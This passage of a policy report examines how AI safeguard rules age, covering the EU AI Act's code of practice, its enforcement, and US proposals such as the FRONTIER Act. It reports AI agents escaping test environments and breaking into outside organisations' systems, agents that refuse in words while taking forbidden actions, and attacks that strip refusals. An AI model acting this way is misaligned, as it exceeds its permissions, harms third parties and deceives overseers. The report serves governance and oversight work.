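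Caputo accepts that these provisions help, but expects the threshold to matter more in practice than a presumption should, because it gives regulators a definite cutoff. This seems right, because designating a model on other grounds takes staff who can examine it, and those staff are scarce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. A year earlier, the drafters had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

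The threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter, as long as someone regularly checks for dangerous models below it, because a smaller model isn't necessarily safe.

### A duty to achieve a result

The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply. Others have to show that their own measures are adequate, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

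The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples of that pressure. Developers must also account for how they will release the model. The chapter doesn't set a refusal rate or require a particular filter.

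It does list examples of suitable measures, including several safeguards from the chatbot period:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring or filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
- training the model to refuse some requests
- giving access in stages, for instance to vetted users first, or holding back the parameters at first
- tools that help other companies reduce the risks
- techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
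- techniques for making groups of agents safer
- newer methods, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect.

Because safeguards must withstand attack, two of the listed examples, filters and refusal training, are less useful for an open-weight model. Users can remove either from a downloaded model, so a developer who takes Measure 5.1 seriously would have to rely mainly on other safeguards, such as filtering the training data or delaying the release. The developer could also show that the model isn't dangerous enough to need strong refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

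The chapter's testing rules support this approach. Developers must test their safety measures against attack and consider how likely those measures are to become less effective in future. When they test what a model can do, they must match the skills of the people who might misuse it. In their report to the AI Office, they compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The difference is close to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, and developers could not hide it with a good refusal score alone.

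### Keeping up with changes to a model

The chapter also covers changes that the compute threshold does not capture. A developer has to update its report if new tools, more computation at answer time or further training materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately and plans to release it, it has to reassess the risks before release. For example, if a company gave an existing chatbot control of a web browser, the model's training compute might stay the same, but the company would have to reconsider whether its safeguards were still adequate.

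The chapter also says that outside evaluators should have access to a model's reasoning traces, where they exist, and that a developer should tell the AI Office if the traces become harder for people to read. It notes that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Tests have to cover every form of input or output relevant to the risk, so typed questions alone would not be enough for a danger that arises through images.

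These duties apply only to models that the Act already treats as posing systemic risk. A model below the threshold can gain tools and longer reasoning without becoming subject to them, unless the Commission designates it. The code can therefore make up for a poor threshold only for models that these duties already cover.

Under the chapter's review timetables, developers generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months and reassess their overall safety plans at least once a year. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The drafters had suggested a two-year cycle, with emergency changes in rare cases. Companies would have to sign any revised code again, and they can withdraw at any time.

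Two years is a long time in AI, but the main duty in Measure 5.1 may not need frequent changes. If a new attack defeats a filter, the filter is no longer robust and the developer has to do something else, even if nobody has amended the code. The list of examples will probably become outdated much sooner than the duty.

### The difficulty of checking an outcome

Measure 5.1 is much harder to check than China's refusal quota because people can disagree about what counts as appropriate or sufficiently robust. Developers also write much of the standard they judge themselves by. They define risk levels based on what a model can do, decide which risks are acceptable, and justify those decisions to the AI Office.

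The chapter limits this freedom. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has already reached. Developers must leave a safety margin in case users get around the safeguards. They send the AI Office their test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and normally bring in independent evaluators. A regulator with enough specialists could find a weak argument in such a report, but a small team might have to trust much of it.

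The chapter also leaves out much of the everyday harm that agents can cause. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must assess other risks if these could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. The risk of an assistant opening one patient's private record would probably not qualify, although the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira show that agents readily do such things. Other laws, such as data protection law, may apply, but they don't specify how to prevent the tool call that opens the record.

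### What the guidance on agents leaves open

According to the Commission's FAQ, the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent will normally count as an AI system and contain a general-purpose model, so the existing rules for both apply. This partly answers Caputo's worry that the Act's general-purpose rules cover only "models", even though systems and agents may replace models as significant sources of risk.

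But the explanation doesn't specify how much autonomy would lead the Commission to designate a model, or what would count as an adequate check on a tool call. The agent measures suggested in the code include identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These would help investigators trace what an agent did, but only some might stop a harmful payment before it goes through. A developer could treat tool calls as model outputs and monitor them under another item on the list, though the code doesn't spell this out.

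In the FAQ, the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It has sought outside technical help with evaluating their safety and security. Some agents, possibly including those that screen job applicants, will also face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include keeping logs and providing human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that those rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

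### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had duties under the general-purpose rules since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

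The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

The Commission also had real incidents to consider. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test. Soares also reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May.

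In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been sent requests for information. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). These would be the first formal cases under the general-purpose rules, so no ruling yet shows how strictly the Commission will interpret "appropriate" safeguards.

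The cases also raise the question of when the law applies, because these agents caused trouble during testing and much of the Act concerns products that a company places on the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and the code also covers development before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts don't agree on how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

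Recalling a model may also achieve little when companies replace their models so often. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in the same article that a company can respond to a recall order by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

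## Proposals for safeguard rules that outlast a model generation

China's standard sets the share of test questions that a chatbot company's model should refuse. The EU's code calls for robust safeguards on the most advanced models but lets developers choose the method. Legislators elsewhere face the same choice between specific and general rules. In 2026, much of the debate moved to the United States, where members of Congress have proposed several competing plans. The members disagree about how specific a rule should be, who should write the details, and how to change them later.

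### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a scale from general principles to specific rules. A principle might require only that advanced AI systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit regulators who don't yet know which measures work.

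The fine-tuning example would have become outdated quickly. It describes the training behind ChatGPT's refusals, but Anthropic was already using an AI model to judge harmlessness in 2022, and OpenAI later taught o1 its safety rules without human-written examples. Under such a rule, a developer with a better method might have had to keep using the old one just to comply.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's staff and expertise. They say the rules should probably become more specific over time. The right level of specificity can differ between requirements, so they consider nine safety practices separately, including testing models, securing their parameters and preventing misuse.

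The recommendation assumes that developers are best able to develop safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. For misuse, this suggests a law requiring developers to prevent it but letting them choose among filters, refusal training and restricted access. The regulator would decide whether the choice was good enough.

According to the same paper, more detailed rules might work better if these assumptions are wrong. One assumption, that many safety practices are still new, is weaker than it was in 2024. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five practices that developers now use: filtering training data, safety training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. A law requiring all five would in effect ban open-weight releases, because monitoring and access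 control depend on the company running the model. Some legislators may want such a ban, but they should decide on it openly.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law about advanced models has to define them, and that definition can become outdated before the duties the law imposes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers change their models almost weekly and that many existing thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models. Future models may keep learning while people use them, so there would be no finished version to test.

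Ball would regulate the company instead. The rules would cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and security. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI both before and after it gave its models tools, with no change in wording.

The law would still need a way to decide which companies it covers. If it used spending, it could miss a small company that trains a powerful model cheaply, just as a compute threshold can. Good company procedures also don't guarantee a safe product. Ball offers no clear solution for open-weight models whose safeguards users can remove.

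Under Ball's plan, private bodies would write the detailed standards. The government would authorise several competing bodies, and a developer that chose to join one and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The bodies could update their tests without waiting for a legislature. Because developers could choose the most lenient body, the plan includes measures to keep the bodies from lowering their standards to attract them.

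### Company-written and government-written rules

Under California's 2025 law, SB 53, AI developers write and publish their own safety rules and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what they say, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The argument for this approach is that legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. A disclosure law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

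Company-written rules can change fast. OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Few legislatures could have responded within weeks. But a company that can tighten its rules when a model nears a threshold can also move the threshold, and disclosure only lets outsiders see the change.

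Many safety and consumer groups therefore want the government to set binding standards, with independent testing and freedom for states to set stricter rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies set these standards by defining hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the standards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models.

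This plan is based on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The comparison works better for the hazard levels than for the safeguards. A sealed cabinet that contains a virus today will probably contain it in ten years, but a filter that makes a chatbot safe may miss what an agent built on the same model does. The proposal sets a deadline for the first list of safeguards but no schedule for revising it. Examiners inside the companies might notice when a safeguard stopped working, but they would still need the power to require a different one.

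Other plans in Congress fall between these positions. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would give the federal government a role in testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require testing first, then use the results to plan permanent rules.

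### What the FRONTIER Act would fix in law

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte drafted it with Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Congress would set the main duties, and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would fill in much of the detail.

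| Fixed by Congress | Left to the under secretary |
|---|---|
| The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Whether to raise that threshold |
| Large developers publish a safety framework and review it yearly | The minimum requirements for a framework |
| The largest developers hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months | Which evaluators get a licence, and what they must assess |
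| Developers publish a new report after a substantial modification to a model | Which modifications count as substantial |
| Developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | What further information the reports must contain |

The bill would have evaluators judge whether the largest developers' safeguards reduce the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill doesn't require a refusal rate, a filter or a training method. The evaluators' test would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller companies that still count as large would need a yearly audit, but the auditor would check only whether they had followed their own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

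This flexible approach applies to a narrow set of harms. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that opens one patient's record falls far below that threshold. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, but they couldn't add their own catastrophic-risk disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties for developers.

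A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would give officials much less discretion. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also block state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law blocking state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

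### Expiry dates

Legislators can give a rule an end date so that anyone who wants to keep it has to defend it again. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July has no end date for the block.

Expiry dates work less well for safeguards. With a three-year limit, the imaginary August 2022 order that every chatbot must run a text filter would have lapsed in August 2025, almost two years after ChatGPT began accepting photographs. That would have been too late to deal with pictures, and it would also have ended the filtering of typed requests, even though that filtering still worked.

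An end date makes more sense for a restriction that would do harm if it stayed in place by default. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on the facts at that time. Unless an order said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. A company therefore couldn't escape an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it, though it might by training a replacement from scratch.

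### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while officials decide whether it still works. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports this general approach, urging governments to adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them repeatedly as models improve. How well the approach works depends on the time between reviews. Suppose a regulator had adopted chatbot rules on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then reviewed them every year or every two years. The table shows how long each later change would have waited for a review.

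| Change | Date | Wait with yearly review | Wait with two-yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | June 2023 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Llama 2-Chat available to download | July 2023 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Image input in ChatGPT | September 2023 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Agents that operate a computer | October 2024 | 1 month | 1 month |

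A different starting date would change the individual waits, but a longer interval makes long waits more likely. After each review, officials still have to write the new text, consult on it and give companies time to prepare. China's chatbot standard took more than six months to go from publication to taking effect. A yearly review would therefore shorten the time a rule is out of date, but it wouldn't have prevented any of these gaps.

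### Amendment by an agency

An agency can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a law, provided the legislature has given it the power. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The initial training of DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, used only about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. If a model trained with so little compute turned out to be dangerous, the under secretary couldn't change the threshold to include it.

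A threshold that can only go up protects smaller companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, and it addresses the worry that ordinary models will eventually cross any fixed threshold. But it does nothing about efficient models that stay below the threshold. Under the bill, the under secretary must aim for a threshold that covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, which may be impossible if it can only go up. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate an individual model below its threshold.

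The bill deals better with tests that become outdated. Anyone applying for an evaluator's licence would have to explain how their methods will keep up with changes in technology. If the under secretary found that new technology had made those methods obsolete, the evaluator would lose the licence. An evaluator who still judged agents by counting written refusals could therefore be excluded without Congress amending the law.

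That power is useful only if someone in the department understands AI agents well enough to use it. An agency can also weaken its rules as quickly as it can strengthen them, for example after an election. This is a reason to put the basic duties in the law itself and let the agency change the tests.

### New tests when a model changes

A rule can require a new assessment whenever a model gains tools, accepts a new kind of input or becomes available to download, rather than on a fixed schedule. The FRONTIER Act does part of this. Its examples of a substantial modification are releasing a model's parameters, offering a new way to fine-tune it, and adding a new feature. But the change counts only if it makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, so a developer would have to judge the risk to know whether it had to report on it. The under secretary's criteria could solve this by listing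 the changes that always count.

Adding tools to a chatbot would probably count as a new feature and so prompt an assessment. But that assessment would achieve little if it reused the old text-only test, which would miss a forbidden tool call that came with a written refusal. The rule also has to require a test of whatever is new.

A smaller gap is that the bill requires the public report to list the kinds of output a model produces, but not the kinds of input it accepts. If a chatbot began accepting photographs but still answered in text, its entry would not change.

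The timing of the assessment matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them once they are released. The assessment has to come before release and should include tests of a version with its refusals removed, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in regulation.

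Sometimes attacks improve while the model stays the same. Researchers found that they could remove refusals by erasing a single direction in a model's activity, and the method worked on models that people had already downloaded. A rule triggered only by changes in the model would miss this. The FRONTIER Act partly covers it. If a licensed evaluator decides that new information has undermined an earlier finding, the evaluator has seven days to report it. The developer of a hosted model could then repair its safeguards. For downloaded models, the report could warn people but wouldn't fix existing copies.

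### Setting a result instead of a method

A rule can also require a particular test result and leave the method open, but rules of this kind can go out of date too. China's refusal quota, for example, specifies how often a model should refuse and leaves open how to train it. The quota went out of date because it used refusal as a proxy for safety, and refusal stopped being a reliable proxy when models gained tools and learned to give safe partial answers.

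A rule would last longer if it measured something closer to the harm, such as how often a model gives seriously dangerous help or takes a forbidden action. A company could then replace refusals with safe partial answers without breaking the rule, while an agent that refused in words but opened a restricted file would violate it.

The result would still depend on which attacks the test includes. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, held up well against persuasive AI attackers but nearly always failed against a different attack. A company that chooses the attacks could therefore largely determine its own score. Someone independent would have to select the attacks and keep adding new ones, so a rule about results would still need regular maintenance.

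Safeguard rules might last longer if they relied on a shared scale for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal resembles CVSS, a scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. A regulator could require companies to fix any jailbreak above a certain severity within a set time, whatever safeguards they use. Such a rule might still miss tasks that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts, because the attacker can request each part without a jailbreak.

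### How a password rule outlived its evidence

People in computer security argued for a long time about a rule that was easy to check but did little good. For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every 60 or 90 days so that a stolen one would soon stop working. NIST published its influential password guidance in 2004. Its main author, Bill Burr, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it.

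The rule relied on people choosing a new password unrelated to the old one. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina tested this with old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts whose owners had to change their password every three months. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. Many people had made only a small change, such as increasing a number by one. People also tend to choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon need another.

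NIST reversed its position in June 2017. It advised organisations not to require regular password changes, and to demand a new password only when there was evidence that someone had compromised the old one. In 2025 it prohibited systems that follow its guidelines from requiring regular changes. The new advice came seven years after the North Carolina study, and the prohibition eight years after that. The payment card industry's 2022 security standard still accepted 90-day changes as one way to protect accounts that relied on a password alone.

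The comparison with AI isn't exact, because forced password changes rested on a mistake about people, whereas counting refusals was a reasonable test for chatbots until the products changed. But both rules are attractive because an auditor can check them in minutes. NIST's replacement also resembles re-testing a model after it changes, since both are triggered by an event instead of a date.

### The case against flexible rules

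The main weakness of a flexible rule is that somebody has to judge whether a company has complied. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders cannot reliably verify leading developers' safety claims. If a rule requires reasonable steps, a company with good lawyers and most of the evidence has plenty of room to argue that it took them. If the regulator has only a few dozen specialists, the company may in practice be able to satisfy a demanding duty with little more than a persuasive document.

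A fixed rule gives a regulator something to enforce, sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise do nothing, and applies equally to small and large companies. These are good reasons to keep a few fixed rules even though they will become outdated, especially for failures that almost nobody would defend, such as a hosted chatbot that readily answers openly malicious requests.

An outdated rule keeps taking up staff time, as when people maintain a long keyword list instead of checking tool calls. A pass on an outdated test can also mislead customers. A hospital might buy an agent because its model passed the official test, without knowing that the model was tested without tools. Regulators could reduce this risk with little effort by stating on every result which inputs, tools and form of release the test covered.

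The best mix also depends on who has to follow the rule. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers of the most advanced models can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which seems reasonable for companies with billions of dollars and their own safety researchers. The hospital has neither, so it needs specific instructions, such as which records an agent may open and which actions a person has to approve. It also needs the regulator to update those instructions when the agents change.
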